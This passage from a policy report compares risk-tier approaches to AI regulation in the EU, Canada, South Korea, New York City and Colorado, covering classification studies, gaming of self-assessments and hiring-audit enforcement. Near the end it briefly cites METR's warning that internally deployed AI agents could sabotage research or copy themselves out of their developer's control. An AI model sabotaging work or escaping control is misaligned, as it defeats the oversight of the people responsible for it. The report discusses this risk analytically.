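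Adding up points has its own drawback, because low scores in some areas can offset a severe harm in another. A system that earned the maximum for both impact and decision would have 60 points, only 36% of 169. Without points from other areas, it would be at Level II, and no person would have to make the final decision. A system that could ruin someone's life would usually earn points elsewhere too, for instance by using personal data, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III. Under the EU's list, one dangerous use makes a system high-risk, however simple its design.

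South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classifies a system as "high-impact" if it operates in a listed area, such as hiring, and may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company that is unsure whether its system qualifies can ask the science ministry to decide. The law bans no uses outright, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), so providers risk far smaller penalties there than in the EU.

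The European and Canadian schemes both rely on organisations to classify their own systems, and organisations can game either one. In the EU, a provider might describe a ranking tool as an aid to filing to avoid the high-risk tier. The profiling exception blocks the easiest way to do this for hiring tools. A false description is also hard to keep up in public, because anyone who reads an advertisement for software that "ranks your applicants" can see that the system is high-risk.

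In Canada, officials can change their answers instead. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an earlier online version of the form, displayed the score on the page and invited departments to use the form as often as they needed. A department can use this to see which safeguards would make a difference, but an official can also use it to find the answers that produce Level II.

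An official may be able to lower a tool's score without lying, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about safeguards, since a department shouldn't get credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on questions about risk, it gives a department that doesn't know the answer the lowest risk score. If the department with the CV tool didn't know the answers that had given it nine of its 93 points, its raw score would fall to 84, or 49.7%, and the tool would drop to Level II without any deduction for safeguards. Departments have to publish the final results and be ready to produce evidence, which should discourage them from inventing answers. But an outsider who reads "unknown" can't easily tell whether anybody tried to find out.

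## Do risk tiers put systems in the right class?

A system can end up in the wrong tier because someone manipulated the answers on a form or because honest people read the same law differently. Courts haven't yet had to settle such disagreements over the EU's high-risk category, whose duties start only in December 2027. Researchers have instead classified samples of real systems themselves, or asked several people to classify the same system and compared their answers.

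### How many systems are high-risk?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, its impact assessment estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Two German studies have since produced higher figures.

For *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI, examined 106 systems that companies use in areas such as personnel and production. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The report has separate chapters on the unclear cases in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

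The second study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), covers 628 German start-ups. The researchers collected descriptions of 2,451 AI uses from the companies' websites, had five language models vote on the class of each use, and asked two reviewers to check the results. They then gave each start-up the class of its riskiest use. They found no banned uses and could not classify 69 of the start-ups.

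| | What was counted | High-risk | Lower risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's estimate, 2021 | All AI applications | 5–15% | 85–95% | Not estimated |
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 company systems | 18% | 42% | 40% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | 628 start-ups, by riskiest use | 23% | 66% | 11% |

The institute leaves out the unclear cases and counts 142 of 559 start-ups, or 25.4%, as high-risk. It concludes that the Commission's estimate doesn't apply to German AI start-ups. But the Commission was estimating the share of applications, and a company with several applications has several chances of being counted as high-risk. The start-ups had about four uses each, so if 7% of all uses were high-risk and they were distributed at random, 25% of start-ups would have at least one (1 − 0.93⁴). The result is therefore compatible with a figure near the bottom of the Commission's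 range. The real share is probably higher than 7%, because a company that makes one hiring tool is likely to make another, but the published figures don't show how much higher.

The 2023 result is also less of a contradiction than it looks, because 18% of 106 is 19 systems, only three more than 15% would have been. The sample wasn't random either. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which contains the 2023 classifications, warns that most of the systems are industrial and that the data lean towards Germany and the EU. The researchers also worked from three competing drafts of the Act and didn't consider the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. The 2026 study ignored this exemption too, because there was no official guidance on it, so both studies may have counted some exempt systems as high-risk.

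The start-up figure also depends heavily on who did the classifying. The language models put 197 of the 559 start-ups (35%) in the high-risk class, and the reviewers moved 55 of those to a lower class. In all, the reviewers changed 58 labels, 57 of them to a lower class. The models may have rated the risks too high. But the reviewers saw each model's label before giving their own, so they may have checked higher-risk labels more closely than lower-risk ones.

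The unclear cases are more informative than the headline percentages because they show why some systems are hard to classify. One start-up sells software that analyses lithium-ion batteries to improve their safety and lifespan. The reviewers couldn't classify it without knowing whether customers would use it for a safety function in a power grid or a regulated product. In other cases, the reviewers had the facts but weren't sure what the law meant, so better product descriptions wouldn't have helped.

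### Would other people choose the same class?

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI ethics experts' views of the risk level of two open-source systems. The experts came from universities in Brazil and Finland. One system ranks CVs for hiring. The other outlines organs and other structures in medical scans and predicts statistics about the patient's body.

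All five people put the hiring tool in the high-risk class. On the medical tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one couldn't tell. The medical tool is harder to classify because the Act bans some software that sorts people by their biometric data, lists other such software as high-risk, and leaves the reader to decide whether producing body statistics from a scan counts as sorting people.

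The researchers had picked the medical tool because its class was contestable, so the split doesn't show how often experts disagree about ordinary products. The experts were also assessing a program that had classed both systems as high-risk, and that classification may have influenced them. Still, the result suggests that the CV tool is an easy case, as expected for a use the Act names.

People in industry have to classify systems that the Act names less clearly. For *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner built an online questionnaire that leads users through the Act's tests, and tried it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched 11 of the employees classify real systems from their work, and the other 67 used the questionnaire alone.

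The employees had trouble with the definition of an AI system, and more trouble with the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a machine or vehicle is high-risk. The Act defines this term differently from some of the product laws it refers to, including the EU's machinery regulation, so an engineer who knows the machinery definition may apply the wrong one without noticing. To classify a system that is part of a product, the employees also had to know whether any of 20 other EU laws required an outside body to assess that product. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine singled out the one about other EU laws. For such products, the overlap between laws may be a bigger obstacle than anything in the AI Act's own list.

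Some employees also misread the section on banned practices. They considered how someone might misuse their system rather than its intended purpose, and so chose too high a class. Schnitzer and colleagues did not compare the employees' answers with a correct classification, so their study shows where people struggle but not how often they misclassify a system. The researchers collected their data before February 2025, when the Commission published guidance on what counts as an AI system.

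Language models have done fairly well at sorting test cases into risk tiers. In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), 82% of the scenarios that the tested system labeled high-risk were high-risk according to the answer key, and the system found 88% of all the high-risk scenarios. It had more trouble separating limited from minimal risk, where a few keywords in the description could change its answer. Newer models will probably score higher, but if experts disagree about whether a medical tool is high-risk or banned, matching the answer key only shows that a model agrees with one side.

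Classification can also involve a company's legal role. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) includes a hard question about a contractor that licenses an AI system, trains it further on local data and puts it into service under its own brand. The paper's model answer draws on six provisions of the Act because the contractor may have become a provider, with a provider's duties.

None of these studies had a large group of lawyers independently classify the same varied set of products, which would be the most direct test of whether the tiers are clear. Having 30 lawyers classify 50 product descriptions wouldn't be expensive, and it would show which parts of the list produce disagreement.

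### What the draft guidelines tried to settle

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in three parts on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The Commission's page presents them as drafts, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft also predates the July amendments, which changed the definition of a safety component.

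Several of the examples are about hiring. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act High-Risk Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, software that schedules interviews or that recognises and organises the information in CVs can be exempt. A sorting system loses the exemption if it makes a value judgment using information that matters to the decision. On that reasoning, a program could copy "three years at a bank" into a field for work experience and remain exempt. If it labelled the experience "relevant", it would probably be high-risk, even if the employer saw the label as a minor convenience.

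Another example is AI that closes a lift's doors and detects obstacles. Its provider may intend only to move people efficiently, but the draft treats it as a safety component because the doors could injure someone if the software failed. The draft treats lane assistance in a car the same way, even if the provider meant only to make driving more pleasant. Software that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component, because its failure wouldn't injure anyone.

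Under the draft, a provider also can't take a listed system out of the high-risk class by having a person check its output, because the check doesn't change what the system is for. The American approach to federal hiring is nearly the opposite, since an official's independent review can keep a screening tool out of the high-impact class. The European approach is harsher on an employer whose recruiters do read every CV. But an inspector can apply it by reading the provider's brochure, whereas the American approach depends on how carefully officials read, which is hard to observe.

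### Politics and measurement

Critics of the EU's tiers object that the list of high-risk uses came from political negotiation rather than measurements of harm. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that much of the Act is not truly risk-based, because legislators fixed the categories in advance, relied on little empirical evidence and didn't properly weigh risks against benefits. Claudio Novelli and colleagues propose assessing systems in particular scenarios by the hazard, who is exposed to it and how vulnerable they are, much as climate scientists assess flood risk. A café's use of the CV tool might then fall into a lower class than a bank's.

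The history supports part of this objection. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Commission has never presented a method for calculating it. Tobias Mahler had studied the same gap in the 2021 proposal.

However, Gasiola and colleagues also show that calculation leaves a lot of room for choice. The simplest method is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity and add up the results:

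expected risk = Σ (probability of a harm × severity of that harm)

Suppose a fault in the CV tool wrongly rejects one applicant in every 1,000. For a single applicant, the probability of harm is 0.1%. For an employer with 1,000 applicants, the probability of at least one wrongful rejection is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For a provider whose customers screen 100,000 people a year, harm is practically certain, and about 100 people will be wrongly rejected each year. All three figures are correct, and a provider that wanted a low-risk label would report the 0.1%.

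The provider could also get a lower risk estimate by testing less. If it tested the tool on 200 applicants and saw no wrongful rejections, it could put the probability at zero, which would make the expected risk zero too. But a test this small can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate of about 1.5%, or 1,500 people out of 100,000. Gasiola and colleagues call choosing a convenient method "risk hacking", and warn that it is likely if providers choose how to measure their own risks.

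Even when the numbers are accurate, multiplying probability by severity can rank the worst harms too low. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harm of severity 1,000, and another has a 20% chance of causing a harm of severity 2. Their expected risks are 0.1 and 0.4, so the second looks four times as bad. A regulator that considered severity first would start with the first system. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act works this way, because it bans or lists uses that could do serious harm, and probability mostly matters afterwards, when a provider claims an exemption.

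Although the list of high-risk uses has political origins, it prevents providers from using a flattering risk calculation to take a CV-scoring tool out of the high-risk class. The drawback is that the tool is regulated even when a café uses it to sort 12 job applications.

Defenders of the list add that the Commission can amend it, a power that survived the July 2026 changes. So far the Commission has been slow to do so. In its annual review of 22 May 2026, it found that amendments would be premature, Addleshaw Goddard reports. It listed subjects to watch, including therapy chatbots and designs that addict or manipulate users. It also recognised a possible gap in the law on AI that generates child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but put off a fuller evaluation. Two weeks earlier, the EU's legislators had provisionally agreed to ban such systems. They could act fast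 because the harm was obvious and few people would defend the product, which isn't true of most candidates for the high-risk list.

### Can rights be weighed?

A deeper objection is that the Act protects fundamental rights, which shouldn't be traded against benefits. Otherwise, a large enough saving for employers could justify discriminating against a few applicants. In its impact assessment, the Commission accepted that effects on fundamental rights couldn't be quantified, at least not in money.

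Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already balance rights against one another, and sometimes put a price on them. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data to another country. Judges and legislators can also rank harms without pricing them, for instance as low, medium or high. The Act bans inferring emotions at work except for medical and safety purposes, which seems to reflect such a judgment. The intrusion is just as great when the purpose is medical, but legislators thought the purpose could justify it.

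Ranking harms is easier to defend than giving them numerical values, but it allows fewer comparisons. A regulator that knows only that wrongful rejection is a "medium" harm and loss of privacy a "low" one can't work out whether 1,000 losses of privacy are worse than ten wrongful rejections. Gasiola and colleagues accept that some intrusions reach the core of a right and outweigh any purpose, which is why they think a ban can be justified. Their approach permits trade-offs for all other intrusions, so someone who thinks rights should never be traded will reject it.

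### Just below the line

Two similar products can face very different duties. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of software that plans workers' shifts. The software may be low-risk if it uses only neutral information, such as how many customers a shop expects, but it may easily become high-risk if it also uses employees' characteristics.

A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply with the Act for one high-risk product. The median start-up in each risk class had raised less than €2.5 million, so compliance could take a tenth of its funding or more. Founders therefore have a financial reason to keep their products out of the high-risk class, since products below it face little beyond voluntary codes of conduct.

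Any threshold has this effect, and it isn't always bad. If the makers of shift-planning software leave out workers' personal characteristics to avoid the high-risk class, they have probably made a less intrusive product. Discrimination and data protection law also apply on both sides of the threshold. More tiers, as in Canada, would make each increase in duties smaller but create more boundaries to dispute and game. The duties above the threshold also vary, because the Act requires providers to take a system's intended purpose into account when they apply them.

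The objection is stronger when a provider changes only the product's description and the product stays just as intrusive. Whether the provider gets away with this depends on who checks.

### Providers as judges of their own exemptions

The EU AI Act lets the provider of a system on its high-risk list decide whether the system is exempt because it poses no significant risk. An exemption saves the provider the cost of complying with the high-risk rules, so critics say the provider shouldn't make that decision.

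Providers must document and register any exemption they claim, and they can be penalised if an authority finds that they misused it, which partly addresses these objections. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty, but the July 2026 amendments kept it. The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, notes that the draft guidelines also encourage employers and other deployers to look up a claimed exemption before they buy. For example, an employer that finds a "CV organiser" in the database, but sees in the sales demonstration that it ranks people, has good reason to question the exemption.

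However, the register includes only providers who accept that their system is on the list but claim that it is exempt, so it is useful mainly for catching providers who are honest enough to document their exemption. A provider who decides that its system was never on the list doesn't register, and an authority may not learn that the product exists until somebody complains. American agencies similarly relabelled uses of AI as not high-impact far more often than they applied for waivers.

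### Software with many purposes

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which suits a tool built to rank CVs better than a chatbot that can rank CVs and do many other tasks. The appliedAI Institute for Europe warns that a system may not always have a single intended purpose, and found that many start-ups sell the same product to several industries.

The draft guidelines deal with this by making the provider responsible for how it presents the product. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service doesn't exclude that use if an advertisement shows a recruiter ranking candidates. Providers also can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system up. Suppose one AI agent extracts facts from CVs, a second looks up the job's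 requirements and a third ranks the applicants. The first two might be exempt if sold separately, but the draft requires all three to be assessed together.

This closes some loopholes, but it may lead cautious providers to add long lists of forbidden uses that customers ignore. If an employer ignores such a ban and ranks CVs with an office chatbot, the chatbot's tier is still formally correct, but the provider's duties may fall on the employer, which has little ability to carry them out. The EU has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind such products, based on a model's capabilities rather than its use.

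### Where the vagueness goes

Risk tiers make it much clearer who has duties than a principle such as "be fair" does. But the terms that define a tier's boundaries, such as "significant risk" and "safety component", are still vague, and so are the duties within it.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) examines one of those duties, the requirement that high-risk systems achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The tool in the earlier example shortlisted 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups. If accuracy means the share of all applicants whom the tool classifies correctly, it is 80% accurate for group A and 92% accurate for group B, because B has more unqualified people and the tool rejects most of them. A tool that rejected everyone in group B would still be 80% accurate for that group. The provider therefore has to decide how to measure accuracy before it can decide what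 level is appropriate, and the word "appropriate" doesn't settle either question.

Legal experts also differ when they judge compliance with such duties. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training assessed whether extracts from AI systems' technical documentation complied with the Act, with three people reading each extract. Their agreement was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers call this moderate, and too low for strong conclusions.

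Software can make the duties more specific, up to a point. The program that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested turned the Act into 126 requirements for the hiring tool. Most of the experts rated nearly all of the requirements sampled from the two systems as correct and specific to the system. But they judged the requirements against the Act's wording, and a requirement can match a word like "appropriate" without giving a number.

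In Kaplow's terms, the EU has written a rule about who has duties but left many of the duties as open-ended standards. This is still better than a voluntary promise to be fair, because providers have to produce figures that an authority can dispute. But until authorities and courts have decided some cases, providers of hiring tools will mostly decide for themselves what is appropriate.

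## What happens when a law regulates a single use of AI?

A law about one use of AI can be more specific than the EU's rules for a whole risk tier, because its drafters have to consider only one kind of product. New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates software for hiring and promotion, specifies which statistic employers must obtain, how often, and where they must publish it, rather than requiring an "appropriate" level of fairness. The city council passed the law in November 2021 and the city began enforcing it in July 2023, so there is some evidence of how employers responded.

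### What the New York law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to *automated employment decision tools*. These use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output about a candidate, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, it does so if the employer:

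- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that someone reached on other grounds

The law covers the employer's CV-screening tool because the employer rejects everyone below the cut-off without reading their CVs. The law applies to screening at any stage, so it covers the tool even though recruiters interview the people on the shortlist and choose whom to hire.

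An employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a *bias audit* of it within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. In the city's example of a CV-screening tool, employers selected 48% of men and 47% of women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. The auditor can't have helped to build or sell the tool and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the provider. But the provider may arrange the audit, and the city doesn't approve auditors.

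The employer must publish the ratios on its website, with the number of applicants in each group. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

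### A ratio of 0.4 and no pass mark

The CV tool shortlisted 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so the employer would have to publish a ratio of 0.4 but could keep using the tool. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that employers don't have to take any particular action after a bad result. An employer therefore breaks Local Law 144 if it uses an unaudited tool that selects all groups at the same rate, but not if it publishes a ratio of 0.4.

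Other laws may still forbid the tool. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb from the US federal employment guidelines of 1978, agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of *adverse impact* if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. Adverse impact means that a practice disadvantages a group, even if nobody intended it. New York took its ratio from the same guidelines but left out the 0.8 threshold.

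A ratio of 0.4 is far below that threshold but doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The employer can defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a similar test in New York State law, under which the employer must also show that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need.

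Turning the four-fifths rule into a strict pass mark would be risky. To reach 0.8 without shortening group A's list, the employer would have to shortlist 400 people from group B, which has only 200 qualified applicants. Small groups would also pass or fail by chance. In the city's example, employers selected seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids such chance results, but the smallest groups may get no ratio.

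The federal government has become less likely to act on a low ratio since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to adverse impact cases. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) criticises this attack on what she considers one of the few existing protections against biased hiring software. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law. Applicants can still sue, and a published ratio of 0.4 would help their lawyers, so the employer with the worst result has the strongest reason not to publish it.

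### The same tool can have several ratios

The city has a separate formula for tools that only score people. The auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scored above it. This formula would probably apply if the provider supplied only the scores and the employer set the cut-off.

With 2,000 applicants, 1,000 would be above the median: the 700 on the shortlist (500 from group A and 200 from group B) and the 300 ranked just below them. If all 300 were from group B, each group would have 500 people above the median and the ratio would be 1.0. If all 300 were from group A, the ratio would be 0.25. The shortlist would be the same in both cases, so an applicant from group B would have the same chance of being on it.

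Before enforcement began, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) showed in *Local Law 144* that the median formula can underestimate bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Employers often interview only the top tenth of applicants, so a difference near the top matters much more than one in the middle.

The auditor also has to decide what to test, even when a law prescribes a formula. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. Suppose recruiters read the rejected CVs from group B and add 100 people to the shortlist. The ratio would be 0.4 for the tool alone but 0.6 for the whole process.

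### Why so few employers published audits

Few employers published anything at first. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported in September 2023 that a search and tips from lawyers and auditors had turned up audit results from only five companies. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13.

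The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it in a way the law doesn't cover. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law applies to them. An employer that decides it doesn't apply doesn't have to publish its reasons or even reveal that it has the software. Its website looks the same as that of an employer without the software, or of one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*.

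The employer with the CV tool could easily escape the law. Suppose its recruiters rate every applicant out of ten, and the employer gives this rating and the software's score equal weight. The score no longer has more weight than any other criterion, so the law doesn't apply. But if recruiters give almost everyone a seven, differences in the software's score will still determine nearly the whole shortlist. An inspector would need the recruiters' ratings to discover this.

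The city council's wording was broader than the three-part test, which the agency added when it wrote the rules. In January 2023 the New York Civil Liberties Union warned in testimony that the proposed rules would "stymie the law's mandate" (NYCLU, 2023). The low number of audits is consistent with that warning but doesn't confirm it, since nobody knows how many employers would have published audits under a broader definition.

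### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency mostly waited for complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about hiring tools in that period.

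Complaining was difficult. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. Applicants would also have had little to report, because someone who submits a CV online usually can't tell whether software rejected it.

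The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and data. One company may have had several. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison shows how badly the agency reviewed published audits, not how many employers failed to publish a required one.

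The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why there had been only two complaints in two years, or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Relying on so few complaints would leave most employers unexamined.

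The agency's approach has since become tougher. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). A bill before the council would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The evidence on compliance predates all of this, so it describes the law under weak enforcement.

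### Colorado's broader law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act tried to cover many uses of AI at once. It applied to systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential decisions" about education, employment, lending, health care, housing, insurance, legal services or essential government services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers also had to carry out impact assessments. People who received an unfavourable decision could appeal, with human review where feasible. The Act would have covered the CV tool, but also software that chooses tenants, which neither New York's law nor the EU's high-risk list clearly includes.

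None of these duties took effect. The legislature first postponed them from February to June 2026, then repealed the act. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the repeal and replacement to 14 May. The new law applies from 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents it as a shift in focus from the technology to its results. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the new law as narrower than the old one but still significant for the systems it covers.

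Colorado is now debating how much software must influence a decision before it is regulated. The attorney general's draft rules would presume in some cases that a system has a "material influence" on a decision. Crenshaw (2026) asks for a narrower presumption and at least a year to comply after the final rules appear, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objects that this offer is not binding. Campaign groups, including the privacy group EPIC, want stronger rules.

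The act's breadth probably made it easier to defeat, because it gave banks, insurers, landlords and hospitals a reason to oppose the same bill. But the survival of New York's law doesn't prove that narrow laws are better designed, because employers had little reason to fight a law they could decide didn't apply to them.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps turn photographs of people into fake nude images. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the ban, which forbids selling or using AI that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause forbids AI that makes child sexual abuse material, regardless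 of consent.

A company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs can't make it legal with an audit, an impact assessment or a human reviewer. An authority may be able to tell what the app does from its advertisement alone, whereas it would need data on many applicants to detect bias in a CV-screening tool.

The ban is harder to apply to general image generators, which have many harmless uses but can also produce sexual images of people without their consent. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers need "adequate technical safeguards", such as detecting abuse. A generator that blocks 999 of every 1,000 attempts to undress somebody would still produce 1,000 illegal images from a million attempts, and people could reasonably disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until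 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report. Providers of general tools therefore have to comply before they have final guidance, and some will have to assess their products to find out whether they comply.

A ban also suits nudification because almost nobody defends it. Banning CV-screening software would remove good tools along with bad ones, and the recruiters who replaced them could be biased too.

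### What makes a narrow rule work

The three laws differ in when they apply, what a company must achieve, who checks and what a violation costs.

| | New York City's Local Law 144 | Colorado's 2024 act (never applied) | EU nudification ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Tool "substantially" assists or replaces discretion | AI is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | AI makes intimate images without consent, or child abuse material |
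| What a company must achieve | A published audit with any ratio, and notices | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | No such images; adequate safeguards in general tools |
| Who checks | City agency, mainly after complaints | State attorney general | Mainly national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation, counted daily | $20,000 per violation | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

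New York could make it clearer when its law applies by requiring every employer with jobs in the city to declare on its website whether software scores or ranks its applicants. Anyone could then spot a missing declaration. The EU AI Act already treats software that profiles job applicants as high-risk, however much recruiters rely on it, so an employer there can't avoid the rules by giving the software's output less weight. But applying a law this broadly means more paperwork for employers whose software hardly affects anyone.

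A pass mark would give the published ratio some consequences, even without an automatic ban on tools that fall below it. The city could require any employer with a ratio below 0.8 to explain why the job needs the qualifications the tool measures, and to show that it has looked for a less discriminatory method. Discrimination law already works in a similar way, but here the employer would have to justify its tool even if nobody sued. An employer that expected to have to justify a tool might also check it before buying it.

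Somebody also has to look for violations, since applicants can't see enough to report them. An agency could pick employers at random and ask for the tool's scores, the recruiters' ratings and the final shortlists. The Comptroller's review suggests that these investigators need technical help, because city staff missed most of the potential problems even in audits that companies had published.

New York's fines could already be large. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 days could owe $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the others, or $374,000 in all. That would badly hurt a small company, but a bank might prefer it to publishing a ratio that could lead to a class action. A company that expects nobody to check has little reason to worry about the fine, whatever its size.

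### Each new use needs another rule

Narrow wording leaves out similar uses, even within hiring. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to test for bias by age or disability, so an employer could publish excellent ratios for a tool that rejected almost every applicant over 50. The law also doesn't cover software that searches a database of CVs and invites people to apply, because those people aren't yet candidates for a particular job. If such a tool were biased, it could prevent suitable women from hearing about a vacancy, and the employer wouldn't have to publish an audit.

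The council could close these gaps, but lawmaking is slow. Members introduced the bill for Local Law 144 in 2020. The agency then published two drafts of its rules and held a hearing on each before adopting a final version, and enforcement began only in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which might lead to rules on other uses, but each new use would have to go through much of the same process. By Kaplow's reasoning about the cost of writing rules, this is worthwhile for a use as common as CV screening and much less so for one that only a few companies have adopted.

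Employers that recruit in several places also face several sets of rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people about certain uses of AI in employment and has forbidden discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). California's rules on automated decisions begin on the same day as Colorado's new law, but Zweifel-Keegan points out that the two states set very different thresholds for which systems they cover. An employer that uses one CV tool in all four places may have to work out separately for each whether the law applies. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) attributes this patchwork to the lack of a comprehensive national law.

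## Can risk tiers follow what a model can do rather than how it is used?

New York's hiring law and the EU's list of high-risk uses both regulate software according to how people use it. This works poorly for a *general-purpose model*, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into many products. The model inside the employer's CV-screening tool might also write programs, answer chemistry questions and take bookings for a travel agent. Its developer can't list all these uses in advance. Some companies and lawmakers therefore sort models by how capable they are, or by how much computing was used to train them.

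Some harms can also happen before anyone outside the company uses a model. A developer may let an AI agent write code or run experiments for months before releasing it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that such agents could sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company's control, even during training. A test just before release would come too late to prevent such harm. METR pointed out that laboratories have to secure dangerous pathogens long before the research becomes a product.

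### From a pledge about biological weapons to a safeguard

Companies that sort models by ability use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards once a model reaches them. Few people would object to a company's pledge that its AI will not help anyone make biological weapons, but a microbiology textbook also helps a little, so the company has to decide how much help is too much, and for whom.

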